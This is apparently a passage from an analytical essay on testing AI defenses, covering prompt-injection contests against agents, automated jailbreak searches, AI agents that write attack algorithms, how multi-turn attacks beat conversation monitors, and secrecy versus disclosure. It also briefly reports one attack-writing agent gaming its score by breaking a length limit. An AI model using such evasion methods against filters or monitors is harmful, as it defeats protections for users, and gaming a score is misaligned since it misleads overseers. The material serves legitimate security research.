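| Same | 32% | 2.8% |
| 10 times as much | 4.6% | 0.28% |
| 100 times as much | 0.48% | 0.03% |

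When a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake, adversarial training is worthwhile only if almost a third of inputs are hostile, and Raff and colleagues are clearly right about such cases. When a successful attack costs 100 times as much, about one hostile input in 200 is enough. They accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. The PubDef column applies only if every attacker is the kind that PubDef was designed for. If half of them had the weights, the share of hostile inputs needed to justify PubDef would roughly double, and if all of them did, it would never be worthwhile.

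The weak point of this calculation is $p$. Raff and colleagues estimate it for different kinds of attack mainly from their own judgment, and put it near zero for white-box attacks. They sensibly recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which would give a company its own estimate. But $p$ also depends on the defense. If people learn that a fraud detector is easy to fool, more of them will try, so a low rate of attacks last year doesn't show that it is safe to leave the detector undefended.

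Apruzzese and colleagues want every threat model to include this kind of calculation for both attacker and defender. An attack that costs more than it earns is unlikely, and defenders should spend first on threats that are likely and damaging. They write that researchers may still properly assume attackers with perfect knowledge, while companies, which have limited budgets, may reasonably put more common threats first. They also defend research on defenses against attackers with limited knowledge, even though some people will say it violates Kerckhoffs's principle. They argue that such attackers are likely and deserve attention too.

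Raff and colleagues recommend controls around the model instead of a robust model. A company can require a credit card or an access key before returning predictions, add rules written by people, and retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. They apply these ideas to eight publicized cases. In one, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's facial recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues argue that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented much of this fraud, whereas a more robust face classifier was not the obvious answer. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also points out that building adversarial inputs is only one of the methods open to attackers, and that it is unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems.

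Two other cases show attackers getting much more information than the critics usually expect:

- **Cylance.** This antivirus product used a list of harmless features to avoid false alarms. Because the company sold the product to home users, anyone could take it apart and find the list. Adding text from the list to a malicious file made the product classify the file as safe. Raff and colleagues say that robust machine learning was one of the only options here.
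- **Proofpoint.** The company's spam filter left information about its decisions in the emails it processed. Outsiders used this to train a copy of the filter, built attacks on the copy and transferred them to the original. Raff and colleagues think that no particular fix was needed, because other parts of the company's system still worked. They base this on the company's own response.

In a third case, a misconfigured web service exposed a facial recognition company's training data and code. Raff and colleagues regard this as mainly a failure of basic security, with a robust model only as a second line of defense. Those priorities are reasonable, but a second line of defense is useful precisely when the first one fails. Kerckhoffs likewise assumed that an officer could lose the cipher in battle.

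The controls need testing against attackers who know about them. Some would still work, since a spammer who knows that a service requires a credit card still needs a card for each account. Regular retraining is less reliable, because attacks often transfer from an old model to a new one. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, while attackers with the weights always succeeded. That is a large reduction, but if each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, an attacker who could make three attempts would get through about 70% of the time.

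Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the cheapest way in as companies close the easier routes, so they think robustness should be in every company's long-term plans. They recommend that governments, banks, and companies whose models end up in other companies' products address robustness now. For these organizations, past attackers are a poor guide to future ones, because a state or a criminal group with enough to gain can afford to learn how a defense works.

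## The objection that informed testing costs too much

A company that accepts the case for informed testing still has to pay for it. Telling a tester how a defense works costs almost nothing, because the developer already has the description. Working out how to exploit the defense is expensive, and few companies or university groups could do that properly for every defense they build or buy.

### Where the money and time go

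Of the resources that informed testing needs, computing power is the easiest to measure. GCG, the gradient-based attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) on a single 20-token string, so a tester who wants a separate string for each of 100 harmful requests needs 25.6 million. The search attack that Nasr and colleagues ran against AI agents used at most 800 queries per scenario, or 64,000 for all 80 scenarios, which is a quarter of what GCG uses on one string. Each of those queries takes more computation, though, because it runs a whole agent, and other language models write and grade the attempts.

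Skilled labor is harder to measure than computing power and probably matters more. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen image defenses and had to tailor the attack to each one, because no single strategy worked against them all. They read the paper and the source code, guessed why the original tests might have missed something, and rewrote the attack until it worked. The finished attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only well-known techniques. More computing power alone would probably not have prevented the designers' mistakes.

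One common mistake was optimizing an objective that doesn't measure success. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, and gives each image one margin per component, which is positive when the image fools that component. If the attack adds the margins, an image with +9 and −1 scores 8, while an image with +1 and +1 scores only 2. The search will favor the image that one component still catches, and running it for longer won't help. Scoring each image by its smaller margin fixes this without extra computation, but someone has to notice the problem.

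### What 500 people found

Nasr and colleagues ran a red-teaming contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections on a web page, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Shorter successful injections earned more points. Nobody told the participants whether a defense was in place.

The earlier comparison between people and the automated search covers the 29 scenarios that both attempted. People together broke all 29, and the search broke 20. This comparison favors the people, because many of them tried each scenario independently and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

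People broke all nine scenarios that the automated search failed to break, so a company that can afford only automated tests can trust a successful attack but shouldn't treat a failed one as a sign of safety. Hiring a single human tester might not help much either, judging by the individual results. The group's advantage seems to have come from many people trying different ideas. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to improve if it gets several independent runs, which a small company could arrange.

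Prize money averaged $500 per challenge, excluding the cost of building and running the platform. The contest also shows that a large and varied group can break a defense without knowing about it. A tester with less time needs the description of the defense more.

### Standard suites, checklists and public code

The reply to the objection that takes the least work is to agree on a standard suite of attacks as a minimum. Croce and Hein published one for image classifiers in 2020, an ensemble of attacks with no parameters to tune. A suite catches careless mistakes and makes results easier to compare, but it can't include an attack on a weakness that only the new defense has. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to their own.

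Developers who know which attacks a suite contains can also train against them and get good scores that don't carry over to other attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their own automated attacks this way.

Checklists, such as the one in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, also take little effort to use and help testers find faults in their attacks. They have changed how researchers test defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All thirteen defenses they examined still failed, so a designer can follow the advice to use an adaptive attack and build a poor one.

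Developers can also release their code and let other people attack their defenses. This shares the work, but only if the code runs and somebody wants to attack it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, collected 211 papers on image defenses with public code and managed to run the defenses from only 46. For most of the others, a few hours of work weren't enough, usually because the code relied on outdated software or came without instructions. They also point out that academics don't usually count breaking one defense as a research contribution, which is why published attacks tend to cover many defenses at once. If nobody has broken a defense, it may be because nobody has tried.

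### Cheap tests as a first screen

A static test takes little work because the tester can reuse existing prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six jailbreak defenses on six models that anyone can download, using a single workstation and 100 prompts, most of them from public sources. Their attacker doesn't know which defense is in place. They argue that this is a fair test of a defense's basic assumptions, because claims about stronger attacks can't excuse a defense that fails against ordinary public prompts.

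Although the prompts weren't adapted, the testers knew the defenses well. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes about attacks and predicted how it would fail if the assumption was wrong. One defense, a perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It works on the gibberish that GCG produces, but most public jailbreaks are fluent stories and role-plays. As predicted, the filter flagged none of the 3,000 records.

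None of the defenses gave consistent protection. Single prompts succeeded 13.33% of the time with no defense and between 10.66% and 16.00% of the time with a defense. These averages depend almost entirely on two models, because the other four refused all 100 prompts even with no defense. Some of the differences are likely to be noise. For example, the success rate against the Gemma model rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, but a filter that only blocks prompts can't make a model more compliant. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% on another model, has a p-value of about 0.03, and one or two results like that would be expected by chance in 30 comparisons.

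Pratap and colleagues turn their method into an inexpensive audit for companies. A tester writes down the defense's assumption, checks the arithmetic behind any guarantee, looks for cases where the defense makes things worse, and tries at least one attack spread over several messages. The arithmetic can settle a question before anyone runs an attack. Some defenses make $N$ altered copies of a prompt and take a vote, and their guarantee requires confidence that more than half of all possible copies would be safe. Even if all $N$ copies come out safe, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share is only

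$$0.025^{1/N}$$

which is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six. A defense that uses five copies therefore can't guarantee anything this way, however well it performs.

The step with several messages matters because attacks in longer conversations succeeded against the four models that had refused every single prompt. Even with a monitor watching the conversation, the success rates ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%.

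Screening defenses with a fixed attack saves time when many of them fail, as in the AgentDojo results from Nasr and colleagues. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the fixed attack succeeded more than 20% of the time against four of the seven defenses. If a fixed test takes a day and a careful adaptive one takes 20, testing all seven adaptively would take 140 days, while screening them first and adaptively testing only the other three would take 67. The search attack still succeeded between 71% and 90% of the time against those three, so defenses that pass the screen still need adaptive testing.

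The same screen would have been useless with GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defense, but the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time against the defended versions. Testers should therefore run the fixed attack on the undefended model first. If it fails there, they can't learn anything about the defense from it.

### AI systems that write attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If AI systems could design them, testing would take much less human labor.

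Early results from AI agents were modest. In the 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, an agent gets the paper and code for an image defense and must produce images that get past the defense. The benchmark has 51 real implementations and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The best result on the real defenses was 21% broken. Another agent broke 75% of the simplified defenses but only 13% of the real ones, so testing it only on the simplified ones would have greatly overstated its ability. Giving the agents a published attack on the defense didn't help them much.

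A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported much better results on a different task. Its AI agents write the algorithms that search for attack strings, rather than the strings themselves, using a library of more than 30 published methods. An agent proposes an algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, studies the result and tries again, for about 100 rounds. The best algorithms, from two different AI agents, succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning. Another algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 new requests against a model that OpenAI designed to filter harmful requests, compared with 48% for the best existing method.

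The computing cost was moderate. The budget for the larger MetaSecAlign model was $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations per attack. A chip that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second would take just under three hours per attack and about 139 hours for all 50 tests. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, the tests would cost about $420, not counting the work of developing the algorithm.

*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least withstand this kind of automated attack. That is a reasonable minimum where the tester has the model's weights, but it doesn't replace a human who studies the defense. The algorithms that beat MetaSecAlign came from practice on unrelated models with random target text, so they are better general-purpose attacks, and nobody designed them around MetaSecAlign's weaknesses. The experiment on OpenAI's filter comes closer to an adaptive attack, because the agent practiced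 on the filter itself. Neither experiment required an agent to get around a second hidden run or a separate detector. The method also needs gradients, so a company can't use it on a filter it rents from someone else.

The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and one of them did much worse when it started with a single method instead of the full library. That library took years of human work, although testers can now share it. The agents also needed supervision. After one of them ran out of real improvements, it began to exceed the length limit and to start each search from its previous best string. This raised its score on the practice request but didn't improve its results on new requests.

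### Does the attacker's cost count as security?

If a good attack is expensive for a tester, it may be expensive for a criminal too. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the cost of getting around a mechanism compared with the resources of a potential attacker. They thought the idea was familiar from physical security but applied only imperfectly to computers. A safe that takes eight hours to drill is good enough if a guard passes every hour. A company that bases its threat model on the resources of real attackers is making the same kind of judgment.

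Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave out how much computing an attack needs, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defense secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can beat it, but it could still be useful in practice. They only deny that a day of computing is comparable to the work needed to break a cipher.

Whether a day of computing is enough to deter an attacker depends on how often the result can be reused. Let $F$ be the cost of developing an attack, $c$ the cost of each use and $n$ the number of targets. The cost per target is

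$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose the cluster has 100 chips, again at $3 an hour, so a day costs $7,200. Nobody would spend that to steal $500 from one person. But if the attack produces a text that works on 10,000 people's email assistants, it costs 72 cents per person. With a good cipher, finding one officer's key doesn't help find anyone else's, so $c$ is enormous for every target. With many machine-learning defenses, most of the cost is $F$, and an attacker who publishes or sells the method lowers $F$ for other attackers. Automated attack writing is likely to lower it further.

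A cipher designer can also make attacks harder with little extra computation, since each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try and barely slows encryption. Machine-learning defenders rarely get so much added security for so little computation. When MELON protected GPT-5 Mini, the median number of queries in a successful search rose from 58 to 110, but MELON requires extra model calls on every ordinary task.

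The effort an attack requires can still count as part of a defense if the threat model states it and testers measure it with an informed attacker. Testers should report the effort per target, accounting for work reused across targets, and update the figure regularly. A developer who reports only that an attack took a long time has measured one tester's method, and a better method could be much faster.

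### Reporting success against effort

Testers could show the cost by plotting $S(b)$, the share of scenarios that an informed attacker has broken after spending $b$ on each. The usual attack success rate is one point on this curve, at whatever budget the tester chose.

Nasr and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 Mini allow a rough version with two points. They report the share of scenarios broken within 800 queries and the median number of queries among the successful searches. By that median, the search had broken half that share.

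| Defense | Median queries in successful searches | Broken by then | Broken within 800 queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | about 38% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 73.5 | about 24% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 38 | about 35% | 69% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 82 | about 25% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 110 | about 36% | 71% | 66% |

The median alone is misleading because it leaves out the scenarios that the search never broke. By that measure, Prompt Sandwiching appears to make attacks faster, although it stopped slightly more of them. The search broke fewer than half of the scenarios for Spotlighting and PIGuard, so their medians over all scenarios would be more than 800 queries.

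MELON mainly delayed the search, while Spotlighting stopped more of the attacks outright. The delay could help a service that closes an account after 50 suspicious messages, but it helps little if attackers can practice on their own copy of the system, where nobody counts their attempts. Small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Human effort is harder to plot on such a curve. In one contest scenario with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. With one version of GPT-5, the rate rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. These rates depend heavily on who took part and how often they resubmitted the same text, so hours worked would be a better measure.

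A useful report would also include what the attacker knew, how long the attack took to develop and how much each use cost. A curve that levels off may show the limit of one search method rather than the limit of what an attacker can achieve. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but in the 29 scenarios shared with the contest, people broke every scenario that the search had failed to break.

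## Whether keeping a defense secret helps once it is deployed

A bank that puts a filter in front of its email assistant must decide separately what to tell the filter's testers, whether to publish how the filter works, and how much to hide from the assistant's users. The case for informed testing applies only to the first decision. The bank can give testers the filter's code under a confidentiality agreement, publish nothing, and still hide the score at which the filter raises an alarm, much as governments keep some sound ciphers classified.

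A bank that tests its filter as if the details were public knows roughly how well the filter would do if those details leaked. Secrecy might then add protection, make no difference, or make matters worse by driving away people who would have reported flaws.

### Who goes looking for flaws

In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, In-Uck Park and Sunoo Park use game theory to argue that secrecy makes matters worse. In their model, people search systems for security flaws. Well-meaning searchers report flaws so the owner can fix them, while malicious ones exploit or sell them. Examining a system reduces a searcher's payoff by $k$ if the system is closed and by nothing if it is open. When several people examine the same system, each one's chance of finding a flaw first rises with their own skill and falls with the number and skill of the others.

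In the simplest version there are two searchers, one open system and one closed system. Let $V$ be what a searcher gains by finding a flaw first, and let $p_C$ and $p_O$ be the searcher's chances of doing so in the closed and the open system. The searcher picks the closed system if

$$V\,(p_C - p_O) > k$$

Suppose the cost of getting in, $k$, is 1, and a malicious searcher would gain 10 while a well-meaning one would gain 2. The malicious searcher picks the closed system if the chance of being first is more than 10 percentage points higher there, but the well-meaning one needs a difference of more than 50 points. The cost of getting in therefore deters well-meaning people more than malicious ones. Park and Park base the difference in rewards on interviews with ethical hackers, who said they could sell a flaw for "life-changing money" but usually got much less for reporting it.

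Someone who finds a flaw in the closed system is therefore more likely to be malicious than someone who finds one in the open system. But the closed system may still suffer fewer attacks, because people may find its flaws less often. Suppose that the first finder is malicious in 15% of cases for the open system and 40% for the closed one. If somebody always finds a flaw in the open system but finds one in the closed system only 30% of the time, attackers come first 15% of the time in the open system and 12% in the closed one, so secrecy helps. With these rates of malicious finders, secrecy hurts if somebody finds a flaw in the closed system more than 37.5% of the time.

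Park and Park's main theorem deals with this problem by adding more searchers. As their number grows, each one's chance of being the first to find a flaw in the open system shrinks, and those with the most to gain move to the closed one. With enough searchers, somebody almost certainly finds a flaw in each system. Malicious searchers are then more likely to be first in any closed system than in any open one, provided that very large rewards are more common among them than among well-meaning searchers.

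A small number of searchers can be enough. The table gives the average number that suffices when one searcher in five is malicious, the two systems are equally valuable, and examining the closed system costs half of what a malicious searcher gains on average from finding a flaw.

| Well-meaning searchers' average reward, compared with malicious ones' | Skill matters little (best searcher counts 1.2 times as much as worst) | Skill matters more (2 times) | Skill matters a lot (5 times) |
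|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 7 | 10 | 24 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 16 | 46 |
| 95% | 24 | 54 | 434 |

These are cautious upper bounds, which Park and Park had ChatGPT calculate and then checked with a separate program. If the cost of entry doubles, the figure in the bottom right corner rises to 4,303. Far more than a few dozen people try to break a popular chatbot, but fewer than ten people may try to break a filter that screens invoices inside one company, and in that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that openness is safer.

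Park and Park assume that well-meaning and malicious searchers are equally skilled and that at least some well-meaning people can examine an open system for free. If everyone has to pay even a little, their argument about very large numbers of searchers may fail, although they expect the result to hold for realistic numbers. Their idea of openness includes documentation, promises not to sue researchers, and payments for reporting flaws, so a company that hides its code but pays generously for reports is closed in one respect and open in another.

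The theorem also assumes that a closed system is equally hard for everyone to examine. A company that shows its code to selected testers makes the system easier to examine for them alone, so the theorem doesn't cover the bank in the opening example. By the same reasoning, well-meaning people who can examine the filter without that difficulty should find its flaws first more often than they would if it were closed to everyone.

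### The argument that openness helps both sides equally

Another mathematical result, more than twenty years older, leads to a different conclusion. In 2002, the Cambridge security researcher Anderson presented a theorem that opening a system helps attackers find flaws faster and helps defenders by exactly the same amount. He explains it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a 2005 book chapter.

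The theorem relies on an observation about large programs. After $t$ hours of testing and repair, the remaining flaws cause failures at a rate of about $K/t$ per hour, where $K$ depends on how good the program was to begin with. Suppose that closing the system makes every flaw $h$ times harder to find. Then $t$ hours of testing do only as much good as $t/h$ hours would have done on the open system, which leaves more flaws behind. But the attacker also searches $h$ times more slowly, so the rate at which the attacker succeeds is

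$$\frac{1}{h}\cdot\frac{K}{t/h} = \frac{K}{t}$$

which is the same as for the open system.

The two effects cancel only if defenders and attackers face the same difficulty. Anderson also considers a company whose own staff test a program with full access to the code before outsiders test it without access. Let $A$ be the hours of informed testing and $B$ the hours of uninformed testing. Anderson's formulas then give an attacker's success rate of

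$$\frac{K}{hA + B}\ \text{ if the system is closed,}\qquad \frac{K}{A + B}\ \text{ if it is open}$$

Suppose $h = 5$, the top of a range that Anderson quotes for mature software, and the company does 2,000 hours of informed testing. After 1,000 hours of outside testing, an attacker needs about 3.7 times as long to find a flaw in the closed version as in the open one. After 100,000 hours, the attacker needs only 8% longer. So hiding the details after informed testing does help, but it helps less as outsiders do more of the testing. Anderson expected the benefit to fade quickly for commercial software, which might have dozens of testers on the staff and tens of thousands outside.

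Anderson stresses that the theorem holds only in an ideal world, where flaws are numerous and independent, testers find them at random, and developers fix them at once. Any difference between open and closed systems must come from a broken assumption, so the theorem shows what to look at in a real case. He lists many ways the assumptions can fail. Owners of closed systems may deny flaws to protect their reputation. Anderson's team gave one vendor a grace period before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. Fixes also come late, and one study found that IBM repaired flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them.

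Anderson's list also includes who does the searching and why, and Park and Park analyze what happens when motives differ. The two results are compatible because Anderson takes the amount of searching as given, while in Park and Park's game secrecy changes who takes part.

Park and Park call their work "the first rigorous modeling" of security by obscurity and write that they know of no earlier rigorous analysis of the arguments against it. That claim is too broad. Anderson's theorem, which they don't cite, mathematically treats the argument they examine, that outside scrutiny gets flaws found and fixed. They also don't cite Pavlovic's *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), which sketches a game between an attacker and a defender who each have incomplete information about the other. Pavlovic calls that game a crude picture, though, and neither he nor Anderson lets searchers choose between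 open and closed systems. Park and Park can fairly claim to be the first to prove that such choices favor openness.

### Pits and cameras

Both theorems are about how hard a flaw is to find, but attackers also learn from trying. This learning is central to the law professor Peter Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), which compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. A trespasser who falls into the pit, or jumps clear of it, knows where it is and can tell others, so the pit works well only once. A trespasser can walk past the camera many times without learning that it exists.

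Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing makes little difference |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell those who need to know | Military: keep it secret |

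An army can give a better defense directly to its own units, so publishing it would mainly help the enemy. The maker of a program with millions of unknown users cannot distribute a defense privately in this way. Attackers can also target firewalls, mass-market software and encryption repeatedly with little effort, and Swire concludes that secrecy protects these systems much less than it protects a military base.

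The weakness of Swire's scheme is that someone has to judge each factor. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the scheme "semi-mathematical" because it rates factors as high or low without numbers. In a reply to Shostack, Swire agreed that one factor, how much an attacker learns from each attack, is often hard to estimate, and said that surveillance was the one clear area where secrecy matters most.

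Researchers have measured how much secrecy helps machine-learning defenses in a few cases. An attacker who can see a filter's refusals and keep rewording the request soon learns what it blocks. Hiding MELON's design made only a modest difference to the search attack on it. Ignoring the defense reduced the attacker's success much more in the JBShield test, but that attacker also got no feedback from the detector. An outsider who saw every refusal would have learned something from each one.

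A company that monitors for attacks can log suspicious prompts without blocking them, compare accounts, and close a group of them a week later, so the attacker can't tell which message gave the group away. Pavlovic makes a related point about intruders who are already inside a system. A defender has to cover every gap to keep intruders out, but needs only one telltale sign to catch one who is inside. Keeping the list of signs secret makes it harder for the intruder to hide them all. However, silent monitoring lets some attacks through before it acts, which is acceptable for spam but much less so for an agent that can transfer money.

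Swire also suggests digging new pits and filling in old ones at random, so that every attack is like the first. Replacing a secret has the same effect only if attackers need to know it. They didn't need to know DataSentinel's hidden key, because they could inject an instruction for the model to repeat it.

### Flaws that a report doesn't fix

The case for openness depends on what happens after a well-meaning searcher reports a flaw. Park and Park count a system as more secure when such searchers find a flaw first, because the owner can then fix it, but they leave the repair outside their game. Anderson assumes that repairs are immediate. A programmer can often correct the faulty line in ordinary software, but a flaw in a language model may be one of a huge number of wordings that the model mishandles. Training the model to refuse the reported wording can leave similar ones working, as the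 re-tests of trained defenses showed.

Suppose, as before, that the first finder is malicious in 15% of cases for the open system and 40% for the closed one, and that any reported flaw the developer can't fix eventually reaches an attacker. The table shows how often an attacker then ends up with a working flaw.

| Reported flaws that the developer fixes | Open system | Closed system, if somebody always finds a flaw | Closed system, if somebody finds one 60% of the time |
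|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15% | 40% | 24% |
| Half | 57.5% | 70% | 42% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 60% |

If someone always finds a flaw in both the open and closed systems, the advantage of openness is 25 percentage points multiplied by the share of flaws that get fixed, so it falls to zero as that share does. If flaws in the closed system sometimes go unfound, secrecy is better whenever fixes work less than about 82% of the time. The assumption about unfixed flaws is unfavorable to openness, since a searcher can report a flaw privately and tell no one else. Still, applying Park and Park's conclusion to machine learning requires knowing how often a report leads to a repair.

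Anderson gives an example that fits language models closely. A system has a million flaws, each so rare that it would take a billion hours on average to run into it. Together they cause a failure about every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs only about that long to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 of the flaws and has roughly one chance in 1,000 of having removed the one the attacker found. Anderson also reports Eric Rescorla's argument that if flaws are independent, disclosing and fixing them may do net harm, because each repair barely makes the system harder to attack, while anyone who hasn't installed it becomes an easy target.

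But weaknesses in machine-learning defenses are often related, and Anderson shows that this can help attackers or defenders. The security chips that banks used to protect cash machine PINs went largely unexamined for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. Anderson also thought that changes to processors might one day end a whole family of common software attacks at once. The closest equivalent for AI agents is a change in design rather than in training, such as the plan-then-execute systems mentioned earlier.

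Disclosure also helps even if the flaw is never fixed. Customers who learn that a filter fails can protect themselves by taking away the assistant's permission to send money or delete files. If only the developer and the attackers know, customers keep relying on the filter. To protect themselves, customers need the results of tests against attackers who know how the filter works more than they need its code, and a company can publish those results without the code.

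### What AI companies keep to themselves

Park and Park write that AI companies have recently joined software vendors in defending secrecy on security grounds, though they are referring to whole models rather than filters. They add that vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the two motives separately, because hiding something can help a company compete whether or not it makes anyone safer. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society, and expected the same of government agencies because they face no market pressure.

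OpenAI released the weights of a model that filters harmful requests, so the *Claudini* agents could compute gradients on it. Google offers its filter, Model Armor, as a service and does not release the model, but Nasr and colleagues still got past it with a search attack, which needs no weights.

A company can keep a design from the public and still share all of it with testers under a confidentiality agreement, but this lets the company choose its critics. Outsiders who had signed no such agreement made the weaknesses in TETRA's ciphers public. Anderson adds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after its release, because hostile testers try harder.

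Letting testers publish after a fixed deadline gives them some independence. When Anderson was writing, opinion was moving toward this arrangement for ordinary software, on the grounds that little gets fixed without the threat of publication. If the developer can't repair a weakness before the deadline, the notice period still gives customers time to restrict what the system can do.
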